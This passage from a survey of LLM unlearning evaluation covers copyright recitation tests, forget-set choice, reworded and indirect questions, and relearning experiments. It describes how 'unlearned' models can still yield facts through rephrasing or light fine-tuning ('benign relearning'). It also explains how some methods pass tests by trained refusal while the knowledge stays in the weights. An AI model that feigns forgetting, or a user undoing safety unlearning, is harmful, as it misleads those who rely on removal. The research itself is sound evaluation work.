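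Russinovich and Salem tested unlearning on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ten articles of about 380 words each, the models could recite more than 360 words in sequence. After unlearning, the longest match was four or five words. For excerpts from ten famous books learned in the models' original training, the longest match fell to between two and five words. Russinovich and Salem also searched for artificial prompts that would make a Llama model produce the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*. After unlearning, those sentences were about as hard to elicit as reworded versions the model had never seen. This is stronger evidence than a failed prompt because the search adapts to the changed model.

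However, they used only 8 to 20 tokens for their ordinary prompts. They varied where in the text the prompts began, but didn't try the long prefixes that made a large difference for *Beloved* or the word substitutions that worked for Huang and colleagues.

The evidence that the concept survives is indirect. Russinovich and Salem report that performance on four general benchmarks stayed within 1%, though their results show Qwen 2.5 losing about two percentage points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. None of the four benchmarks is about the articles or books in question, so a model that had lost the plot of *Moby Dick* along with its wording could have got the same scores. Russinovich and Salem acknowledge that someone could still draw out the content with a series of yes-or-no questions, as one would expect if the method works as intended.

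In *SUV*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, trying to stop Llama 3.1 8B from reciting passages from 500 well-known books, most of them in copyright. They first searched the books for passages the model could reproduce. For each passage, they had the model write a different continuation in another genre, then trained it to prefer the new continuation to the original. They also removed the part of each update that would have worsened performance on ordinary text, and discouraged changes to weights important for that performance.

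The number of passages with a word-overlap score above 0.5 fell by 98%, from 1,264 to 23. General ability barely changed, with accuracy on MMLU exam questions going from 65.4% to 64.6%. But the worst remaining passage still scored 86 out of 100, so the overall reduction would do little for whoever holds the rights to it. The average score across all passages didn't fall (it was 11.5 before and 11.6 after) because the model had never memorized most of them. Reporting only the average would have hidden both the drop in high-overlap passages and the high scores that remained.

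An example from Xu and colleagues shows how much knowledge of a book can remain after unlearning. Given the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the original model recites the next lines. The unlearned model describes the Dursleys as boring, "if you don't count all the money they made from the wizarding world". The sentence is new and wrong about the plot, but the reference to wizards came from the model, since the prompt mentioned only a respectable couple in Privet Drive. Xu and colleagues present this as a success, which it is for preventing verbatim copying. They didn't ask the model any questions about the books, so this example is the best evidence in their paper of what knowledge the model retained.

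### Who chooses the text to forget?

Both of these methods start with the exact passages to remove. But a songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song may not know where the model learned it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, August 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025, 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, and 12,088 questions about what happens in them. A successful method makes the requested works unextractable without affecting other works or the model's ability to answer the questions.

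Jha and colleagues found pieces of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection of training data. These included a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Passages of 25 or more words that also appeared in the data covered 56% of the song. Matching text can also be older than a song. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" appears in earlier text because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set for a song would miss most of these sources if it contained only the official lyrics, but including every matching document would add a lot of text that has little to do with the song.

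For each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Jha and colleagues usually requested the removal of 50 works that the model could partly recite. They built forget sets in four ways. Two used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, to search either a larger or a smaller collection of training data. The third searched the smaller collection for exact matches, and the fourth used the same passages on which they later tested the model. They then applied SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO. The first two columns of results show how far the number of extractable passages fell, and the others show changes in percentage points. All results are averages over the six models.

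| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | Questions about content | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, larger collection | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, smaller collection | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With all three kinds of search, the models lost at least as much of the works not targeted for unlearning as of the targeted works. Only OLMo 3 32B consistently lost more of the targeted works. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 on the larger collection reduced extraction of the targeted works by 28.9% and of the others by 51.2%. Using the test passages nearly eliminated the targeted text but also removed most of the other songs and books.

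Changing the unlearning method changed the strength of the effect but did not make it more selective. On three of the models, SimNPO with the forget sets from the larger collection had reduced extraction of the requested text by only 10.5%. UNDIAL trains a model towards its own original predictions, with the correct token made less likely. With the same forget sets, it reduced extraction of the requested text by 98.2%, but also reduced extraction of the other works by 83.5%. RMU reduced extraction of the requested text by 32.8% and of the other works by 35.5%, with much heavier damage to general ability.

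Jha and colleagues suspect that the losses spread because works share supporting text, such as stock phrases and common rhymes. This fits their finding that, when the test passages were the forget set, the losses were greater for unrequested songs than for unrequested books. Another possible reason is that the model learned to avoid lyrics in general. The retain set in every experiment was 1,646 extracts from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep reciting other songs. A retain set that included lyrics would help separate the two explanations, and might make the methods look better.

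The forget sets also differed in size. For OLMo 3 32B, the set of test passages had 67,323 examples and the BM25 set from the larger collection had 2,737. The model made the same number of passes through each set, so it received far more training on the test passages. Some of the difference between the last row and the others may come from the amount of unlearning rather than the choice of text.

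CleanSlate's extraction test is also easier to pass than the one for books. It keeps the threshold of 0.001 but uses suffixes of 100 characters, or around 25 tokens, so the average probability per token needs to be only about 0.76. Repetitive lyrics can reach that without memorization. For example, two of the models gave high probabilities to parts of the chorus of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, although it came out in 2025, after their training data ended. In those parts, the suffix nearly repeats the prefix. Some of the passages that counted as extractable before unlearning may therefore have been predictable rather than memorized.

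The content questions ask for details from a work, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep. Before unlearning, the models answered between 22% and 35% of them correctly, with five tries at each. Jha and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two other models could answer without seeing the text, so the set favours well-known or guessable details. The score also combines requested and unrequested works, so it can't show exactly how knowledge of the 50 works the models were supposed to stop reciting changed.

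Question scores can show differences that extraction can't. When Jha and colleagues used the test passages and SimNPO, neither Qwen3 8B nor OLMo 3 7B had any extractable passages left from the requested works. Qwen's score on the questions fell 21.9 points from 34.7%, a loss of well over half its correct answers, while OLMo's fell one point from 27.3%. With UNDIAL, Qwen again had no extractable passages left from those works, but its question score fell only 5.2 points.

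## Tests that keep the content and change the wording

A model can lose a book's sentences but keep its plot, and an extraction test can't distinguish this from losing both. A tester can check by keeping the content fixed and changing the form, for example by asking about a passage instead of prompting for it, making a question multiple choice, or describing a person without giving the name. If the model fails only on the wording used in unlearning, it has lost the wording but not the content. If it fails on every wording and still answers questions about other things, it has lost the content too.

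### Reciting an article and answering questions about it

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores models separately on wording and content. The texts were BBC news articles too recent for the base model to have seen, and the Harry Potter books. To score recitation, the researchers gave a model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. To score knowledge, they had GPT-4 write questions about each passage and compared the model's answers with reference answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a retrained reference model.

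Both scores use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then compares the length of that sequence with the lengths of the texts. The phrase "no hotter than a sleeping cat" scores 83 out of 100 against "no warmer than a sleeping cat" because five of the six words match. "As warm as a dozing pet" means much the same but scores 17 because it shares only the word "a".

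The table shows where the two scores differ. The "Who's Harry Potter" method overtrains a copy of the model on the books, then lowers the probability of any token to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the original does.

| | Recitation | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **News:** original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
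| NPO with a retain-set term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| **Books:** original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

On the books, Who's Harry Potter closed 96% of the gap between the original model and the reference in recitation, but only 12% in answering questions. After NPO, the model recited the news articles far less than a model that had never seen them, yet it answered questions about them almost as well as before unlearning. After gradient ascent, its score on those questions was close to the reference's, but its score on the articles it was supposed to keep fell by half, so it had probably become worse at answering questions about news in general.

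The question score is an imperfect measure of content. One of the sample questions is "What does Aunt Petunia tell her son?", and the expected answer is a line of dialogue from the book, so that question also tests wording. ROUGE-L also gives low scores to correct answers in unexpected words. The reference model for the books was trained on a Harry Potter fan wiki, which served as the retain set, so its score of 28.9 includes any plot knowledge it gained from the wiki. This makes it a suitable reference for deleting the books, but a poor one for removing all knowledge of Harry Potter.

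Newer methods can come much closer to the reference on both scores. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a method called EASE on the news articles. It scored 13.1 for recitation and 32.3 on the questions, against 20.2 and 31.7 for their retrained reference. RMU scored 38.6 and 50.9 in the same comparison. EASE still overshot on recitation, reciting less than a model that had never seen the articles to be forgotten. It also scored lower on the retained articles, with 49.9 against the reference's 56.0.

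EASE gets these results without changing the original model. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. EASE corrects the logits while the model is running:

$$\ell_{\text{EASE}} = \ell_D - \beta^-\,\ell^- + \beta^+\,\ell^+.$$

Here $\ell_D$ is the original model's logit for a token. The logit $\ell^-$ comes from a small assistant model trained on the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it. The logit $\ell^+$ comes from another assistant trained only on those similar retained examples. Subtracting $\ell^-$ suppresses the forgotten material and some of the similar retained material, and adding $\ell^+$ restores the retained material. The constants $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ set the strength of each correction.

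### Plots and characters without the sentences

Questions about a novel can test whether a model knows its plot, but a copyright owner may care more about whether the model reuses that plot in a new story. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *COPYBENCH*. They had GPT-4 list about twenty key events from study-guide summaries of each of 118 copyrighted novels. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and told it to write an original story. A smaller language model checked which of the listed events appeared in the result, and a program searched for the names of characters that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the novel's events or more than three of its characters.

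Llama 3 70B copied events in 6.9% of its stories and characters in 15.6%. In a separate test, it was given the openings of passages from 16 books and continued 10.5% of the passages almost word for word. When Chen and colleagues added a filter that blocks the next token whenever it would complete a phrase from the protected text, near-verbatim continuations fell to 0.6%, but the rates of copied events (7.2%) and copied characters (15.5%) barely changed.

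The measures are rough, since people who checked a sample disagreed with about a third of the events the automatic checker found, and a common first name counts as a match even if the character is a different person. Still, coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the copying, because Llama 2 7B, a smaller and older model, copied characters in only 1.7% of its stories. The experiment doesn't involve unlearning, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. It is relevant because blocking the words had almost no effect on the plots and characters, which in a novel may also belong to the author.

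### Sentences derived from a forgotten novel

Handwritten questions and summaries test only the content that someone thought to ask about. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *The Erasure Illusion* by generating a *surrogate set*, new text meant to carry the content of the forget set in different words.

In their first test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it unlearn one of the novels, which they call Book X. Llama's original training data predated Book X, so the model could have learned the text only during fine-tuning. They scored each sentence of the Book X fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, a membership inference method based on the probabilities of a text's least probable tokens. If even those tokens are fairly probable, the model was probably trained on the text.

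Jia and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how far each fan-fiction sentence was from the novel's sentences. An embedding is a list of numbers, here the model's internal activations for a sentence averaged over its tokens. Sentences that the model processes in similar ways have embeddings close together. Fan-fiction sentences far from the novel's sentences looked less forgotten than those nearby. The researchers had expected a sound measure of forgetting to give similar results at any distance, because all the fan fiction builds on the novel.

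Most forget sets have no fan fiction, so they devised a procedure to create an equivalent:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone.
2. Take a sentence from the forget set and have the original model continue it.
3. Search for extra tokens that move the result's embedding away from those of the forget set.
4. Have the model rephrase the text, choosing each word from a weighted mixture of the two models' probabilities that favours the fine-tuned copy.
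5. Repeat the previous two steps several times, then keep the sentence only if it passes three filters.

The main filter requires the sentence $x$ to be more probable after the extra fine-tuning:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta_f}(x) - \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(x) > \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta_f$ is the fine-tuned copy, and $\tau$ is set so that the sentence must gain more than the least-affected quarter of the forget set did. Another filter excludes gibberish by requiring the original model to assign the sentence a reasonably high probability. The last filter requires the sentence to be at least 1.5 times as far from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set as sentences in that set typically are from theirs.

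Jia and colleagues generated 100 such sentences for each combination of three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B) and three forget sets (Book X, toxic internet comments and texts on hazardous biology). They unlearned each forget set from each model with NPO and, separately, with RMU, which produced 18 unlearned models. They then applied seven measures of forgetting to each. One was the probability of a sentence, and three were membership inference scores. The other three were how much of a sentence an optimized prompt could elicit, its probability after the unlearning was partly reversed, and its probability when read from an earlier layer of the network.

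In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the surrogate and the original sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation, the threshold for counting a disagreement.

| Forget set | Comparisons that disagree | Surrogate looks less forgotten | Surrogate looks more forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book X | 38 of 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 | 2 |
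| Hazardous biology | 22 of 42 | 15 | 7 |

Eight of the nine cases in the last column came from the zlib ratio, which adjusts a sentence's probability for how well the text compresses. The pattern is very consistent for the novel, and it held when Jia and colleagues repeated the NPO unlearning of Llama with four random seeds. For the other two forget sets, about half the comparisons agreed.

The procedure deliberately selects unusual sentences, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often an ordinary paraphrase escapes unlearning. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance filter from 1.5 to 1, the gaps for Llama generally shrank, some nearly to zero. The figure still shows that a low score on the forget set is a poor predictor of the score on text that resembles the set less closely.

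### Would a retrained model know the sentences too?

Jia and colleagues assume that a model unlearned for copyright or safety reasons should also forget any sentence that training on the forget set makes more probable. Whether the surrogate sentences reveal a failure of unlearning depends on this assumption.

The fan fiction is a difficult case for this premise. It was in the fine-tuning data, but Jia and colleagues did not include it in the forget set. A reference model retrained without Book X would still have trained on the fan fiction, so a membership inference method that reports it as training data is correct.

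The generated sentences were not in the training data, but a similar problem applies. The filter measures the effect of training on the book again, not the effect of leaving it out, which is what matters for deletion. A fantasy novel teaches a model about its own characters, but also about castles, dialogue and past-tense narration, which the model could also learn from the other eleven novels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives the words of a surrogate sentence an average probability of 30%, and that more training on Book X raises this to 36%. The sentence counts as derived from the book. But if a model retrained without Book X would give those words 29%, the book contributed very little, and there is almost nothing for unlearning to remove.

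Jia and colleagues offer some evidence that the sentences are more closely connected to the novel. When they sorted Book X, the retained novels and the surrogate sentences by topic, 90% of the surrogates fell into topics dominated by Book X. But when they sorted the surrogates with Book X alone, 63% fitted none of its topics. They suspect this happened because the sorting software relies on embeddings similar to those they had pushed apart, which is plausible. Neither result shows how many of the sentences contain something that a model could have learned only from Book X.

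Cong and colleagues explain why forgetting everything related to the forget set can itself be an error. They consider a set of answers that an unlearning method tries to suppress. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the retrained reference gives to those answers, and let $\alpha$ be the most that the unlearned model may give them. If $\alpha$ is less than $\rho$, then

$$\text{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha.$$

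Here $p_R$ and $\pi$ are the answer probabilities of the reference model and the unlearned model. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to any set of answers. The suppressed answers are one such set, and the two models' probabilities for it differ by at least $\rho - \alpha$. If a retrained reference model would give one of the suppressed answers 30% of the time and the unlearned model does so 5% of the time, the TV between them is at least 25 percentage points.

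A model retrained without Book X could have settled much of this. Llama first saw the novel during fine-tuning, so only the fine-tuning would have had to be repeated without it. If the surrogate sentences had also looked less forgotten than the original ones in that model, the gap would reflect the kind of sentence rather than any trace of Book X. This is plausible because text that a model helped to write is often more predictable to it than a novelist's prose.

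Jia and colleagues would reply that they are testing for the removal of knowledge, whatever its source, and that surrogate sets don't apply when someone wants only particular records deleted. The same dispute over the right reference divides researchers on deletion and safety. Even for a safety request, the tester would need to know what dangerous information each sentence contains, and a rise in probability doesn't show that.

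### One fact in four forms

A test with known facts avoids this uncertainty about content. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built a benchmark called ORT around 200 famous people. It presents facts in four forms:

- a plain question, such as which pseudonym Stephen King has published under
- a sentence with a blank to fill in
- the same sentence with four options, where the model answers with a letter
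- a plain question that the model must answer one character at a time ("B_a_c_h_m_a_n")

The last two forms require the same knowledge as the first two but different output tokens. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the person with "I don't have that information" or a similar reply.

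| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | One character at a time | Plain question about other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% | 3% |

Refusal training had the most effect on the type of question used in training, and it affected questions about people the model was supposed to remember almost as much as questions about people it was supposed to forget. The model seems to have learned to refuse a type of question more than to forget a person. Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on ordinary prose about each person, affected the first two forms about equally but had much less effect when the answer required unfamiliar tokens.

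Multiple choice exaggerates the contrast because evenly guessing among four options still gives the correct letter a probability of 25%. The original model gave it 71.5%, so complete forgetting would have reduced that probability by only about 65%. Refusal training achieved about 9% of this possible reduction and gradient ascent about 31%. Both are still well below the reductions on plain questions.

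In another model, Mistral 7B, NPO reduced the probability of correct answers spelled one character at a time by 80% for the people the model was meant to forget, and by 72% for people it was meant to remember. The model had therefore mostly lost the ability to answer in this form. Without the questions about other people, the 80% reduction could be mistaken for excellent forgetting.

Ye and colleagues' own method, ROCR, makes a small change to one layer so that the model's internal representation of one person becomes that of another. The model may then describe Donald Trump when it reads "Stephen King". ROCR's unlearning carries over to new forms better than that of the other methods, but the probability of the correct answer in multiple choice was still 54%.

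### Reaching a fact by another route

The sample questions in ORT all name the person, and ROCR works by changing how the model processes that name. A question that identifies King by his home state and a film adaptation might not trigger that change at all, as with the indirect questions about Elon Musk in the first section.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SUITE, a benchmark that tests whether a model still reveals a fact when the question is reworded. It covers four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, with 25 facts about each. One fact is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names Challenger and asks for the time, a reverse question gives the time and asks which shuttle it was, and an indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred.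 Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the Challenger facts from Llama 3.2 3B using only direct questions, as in an earlier benchmark. The first three columns show the percentage of these facts the model still revealed, where 4% is one fact. The last column shows the model's accuracy on other facts it was supposed to keep about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight.

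| | Direct questions | Direct and indirect questions | Reverse questions | Other facts about the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RMU appeared to have removed all but one of the facts when questions used the shuttle's name, but more of them resurfaced when questions left it out. The reverse questions are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only a few space shuttles to guess from and one correct guess in 15 variants counts as an unlearning failure. The 80% for indirect questions is more persuasive, because a model is much less likely to guess a number such as 73. SUITE has no retrained reference model to show how often guessing succeeds, since its facts come from the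 models' original training.

This kind of indirect question still depends on the model having stored the answer, but some facts can be deduced even if the stored answer is gone. A model that retains the times when Challenger lifted off (11:38:00) and broke apart (11:39:13) can calculate the 73 seconds between them. Peleg and colleagues cite earlier research in which forgotten facts were recovered through related facts that the model had kept, although that research covered only the kinds of relationship in one database.

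A correct deduction isn't necessarily a failure for a deletion request, because a retrained model that learned both times from other sources could do the same subtraction. It is a failure for a safety request, and fixing it means choosing which supporting facts to remove as well. Removing either time would block this deduction, but the model would lose a harmless fact that nobody asked to remove.

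### Forgetting too much

The last column of the table shows the opposite error. Three of the four methods, when used to train the model to withhold facts about the disaster, also left it unable to answer any of the questions about the shuttle's earlier history. All three used a retain set, but it contained no other facts about this shuttle. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set effectively defines what a model forgets, because it is the method's only information about where the topic ends.

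A single word triggered some of the damage. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the RMU model repeated the word "Answer" over and over. The RMU model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" and ignored "challenger" in lower case. This would explain why the name disrupted harmless questions and why questions without it recovered the facts.

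Peleg and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with reverse questions in the forget set and a retain set that included the shuttle's other history, unrelated uses of the word, and questions with a similar form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Most methods improved. With NPO, the share of facts that reverse questions could recover fell from 92% to zero. With gradient ascent plus a retain-set term, the average score on the material to be kept rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. The model unlearned with RMU still revealed 68% of the facts when they included indirect questions.

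A single request can also mix what a model should forget with what it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test models on such requests. In one version, they joined two unrelated questions, such as what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and the name of a kingdom in the novel series *His Dark Materials*. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter should still answer the question about the kingdom.

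Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question still appeared in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, Llama 2 7B scored 0.31 when it received the harmless question alone and 0.14 when it received both questions. For models that had unlearned facts about famous people, the scores fell to about a third. Hu and colleagues didn't report the original model's score with both questions. The original model might also give a shorter or differently worded answer to the second question, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning.

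Cong and colleagues supply the missing comparison in a similar test, with 232 pairs of questions about the invented authors in *TOFU*. On the harmless half of each pair, the original model scored only 0.255 and the retrained reference scored 0.246. NPO scored clearly lower, at 0.165, but SimNPO scored 0.251 and gradient ascent with a retain-set term scored 0.241. These results suggest that the damage depends on the method, and that answering two questions at once lowers any model's score. They don't overturn the earlier result, because this test used a smaller model and a much smaller forget set.

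Hu and colleagues also tried a subtler change. Without adding a question, they replaced a wrong option in multiple-choice exam questions on ordinary subjects with a term from the forget set. In one algebra question, they changed one of the numbers to "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The correct answers stayed the same, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61% to 50%. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO lost little or no accuracy, perhaps because these methods had made the forget-set terms less probable and so easier to rule out.

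For some questions, it is unclear in advance whether a model should answer or refuse after unlearning. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a biological weapon. Whoever requests the unlearning has to decide whether the model should answer before a tester can count a refusal as a success or an error.

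### Passing every test with the knowledge still in place

If a model states a fact in response to a reworded prompt, and is unlikely to have guessed it, an ordinary user can obtain the fact. One such answer is enough to show that an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge has failed.

A model's failure to answer is much weaker evidence. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, did best in their tests. After unlearning all four topics in turn, Llama 3.2 3B revealed an average of 3% of the facts across all question types, including questions in French and Spanish and role-play prompts designed to elicit the facts. Its accuracy on closely related facts fell only from 44% to 39%. But JensUn++ achieves these results by training the model to say that it is "unable to verify this information", even after it has begun to give the true answer. A model could therefore pass these tests either because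 it had lost the facts or because it still had them but had learned to refuse reliably.

EASE scores close to a retrained model on the news articles, but it leaves the weights trained on those articles unchanged, so the knowledge is still in them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the correction switched on, and its users may never notice the difference. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out the two assistants and query the original model.

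## Relearning experiments

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and then checks whether the missing knowledge comes back. The test is meant to help show whether the model has lost a fact or only learned not to output it, since asking more questions may not show this.

Suppose a model could once give the years of 500 historical events but no longer can. The tester trains it on the correct years for 400 of the events and then tests it on the other 100. A model can't work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain from the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. So if it now gets most of the 100 right, those years must have been in its weights all along, and the extra training only undid whatever was stopping the model from using them.

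### Ruling out other explanations

The argument fails if the 400 facts reveal anything about the other 100. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) describes such a case, in which earlier researchers had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books. Those books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. Other leaks are harder to spot, such as the shared template behind the biographies in *TOFU*.

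To measure how much guessing contributes, the tester gives the same extra training to a comparison model that never knew the facts. Its score on the 100 held-out events is what a model can achieve by learning the style of the questions and ruling out implausible answers. The original model should get the extra training too, since practice on multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score. The tester also needs questions on unrelated subjects to check whether the training improved the model generally.

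Some tests skip the split and train the model on the lost facts themselves, measuring how quickly it relearns them. The number of training steps is only informative when compared with the number needed by a model that never knew the facts. If that model needs ten times as many, the unlearned model had a head start.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, worked out the split-fact test in detail. They began by defining removal for a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer $Y$ if

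$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained model's weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about $Y$ from the weights. In a hypothetical second world, the organization dates from 1949 and models learn that date instead. If unlearning has removed the answer, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which world the model came from.

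This standard applies to a fact rather than a text, so a model retrained without one encyclopedia would still fail it if the date appeared elsewhere in its training data. Nobody can calculate $I$ for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover the answers from the model.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining, its original training on a vast collection of text. These sets were the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from subjects with little in common, and questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from the last set left 785 of its 3,260 questions. The model learned a fourth set, random names paired with random birth years, through fine-tuning.

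The unlearning text consisted of plain sentences such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain." The researchers tried gradient ascent with a retain-set term, RMU, and training on false answers. They then divided the facts into five parts, retrained the model on four of them as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on the 157 questions in the fifth. They repeated this with a different part held out. The test measures knowledge of the facts rather than recall of the wording, because a model can pick "1975" from four options without reproducing any sentence from the unlearning text.

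Their measure of success was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For the three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These figures are for versions of each method that reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. That limit might have made the methods less effective, so Deeb and Roger also strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%. Accuracy on the historical years was still high after retraining.

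They also checked that the test can find facts known to be hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays while letting only the first half of its layers change, then made it unlearn some of them while letting only the second half change. The birthdays were therefore still in the first half. The model scored 35% on the birthdays it had unlearned and 82% on the others. Retraining on part of the unlearned set raised its score on the rest of that set to 83%.

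A failure to recover any facts would be weaker evidence than a successful recovery. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring 400 of them might not restore the other 100. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, and also that their design can't test a capability such as programming, because almost every example contains information about the others.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

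On the random birthdays, retraining still recovered much of what RMU had suppressed, but the recovery rate was below 35% for models unlearned with gradient ascent or training on false answers. Since the original model can't score above 100%, those models must also have scored below 35%. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there is little sign that the birthdays were still in those models' weights.

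Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this may not hold generally. If it does, benchmarks that use fine-tuned facts, like *TOFU*, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, which is what publishers and safety teams mostly worry about.

In an earlier version of the birthday experiment, retraining seemed to recover the information, but a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient ascent and false answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference, but the change is a good reason to check that the facts are independent before trusting an apparent recovery.

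### What counts as recovery

A figure like 88% depends on what it is a percentage of. For example, a hypothetical model might score 64% on four-option questions before unlearning, 29% after unlearning, and 58% after relearning.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the loss that came back | (58 − 29) / (64 − 29) | 83% |
| Final score as a share of the original | 58 / 64 | 91% |
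| The same share, corrected for chance | (58 − 25) / (64 − 25) | 85% |

The 91% makes the recovery look larger than it was, because random guessing would score 25%, which is 39% of the original score.

The correction for chance removes this advantage. If a model guesses evenly on every question it can't answer, the original model could answer 52 questions out of 100 and guessed 12 more correctly, the unlearned model could answer about 5, and the relearned model could answer 44. Dividing 44 by 52 gives the 85% in the last row. If a comparison model that had never learned the facts scores above 25% after the same training, it is better to subtract that model's score instead of 25%. With a score of 31%, the result would be 82%.

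Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is closest to the second row, but they divide by the original model's score after retraining. If retraining had raised the original model from 64% to 66%, their rate would be 58/66, or 88%, and correcting for chance would lower it to 80%. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, since guessing alone would produce a rate of only 38% in this example. They estimate their sampling error at up to 5.5 percentage points. If a paper reports all the scores, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

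### Training on related text

An outsider who wants to reverse unlearning may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. Hu and colleagues asked whether training on harmless text about a related subject would be enough to recover them, an effect they called *benign relearning*. They assumed that the outsider can fine-tune the model, either because its weights are public or because a company sells fine-tuning as a service.

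Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of the invented authors in *TOFU*. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model on text that never mentioned it. When asked to continue a list of famous books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the original model answered "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that named only one of his other books, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. A model is very unlikely to guess an invented title, so the title must still have been in the weights.

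They ran a similar experiment with Harry Potter and Llama 2 7B, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model's answer was "Emily" and the relearned model's answer was "Hermione Granger".

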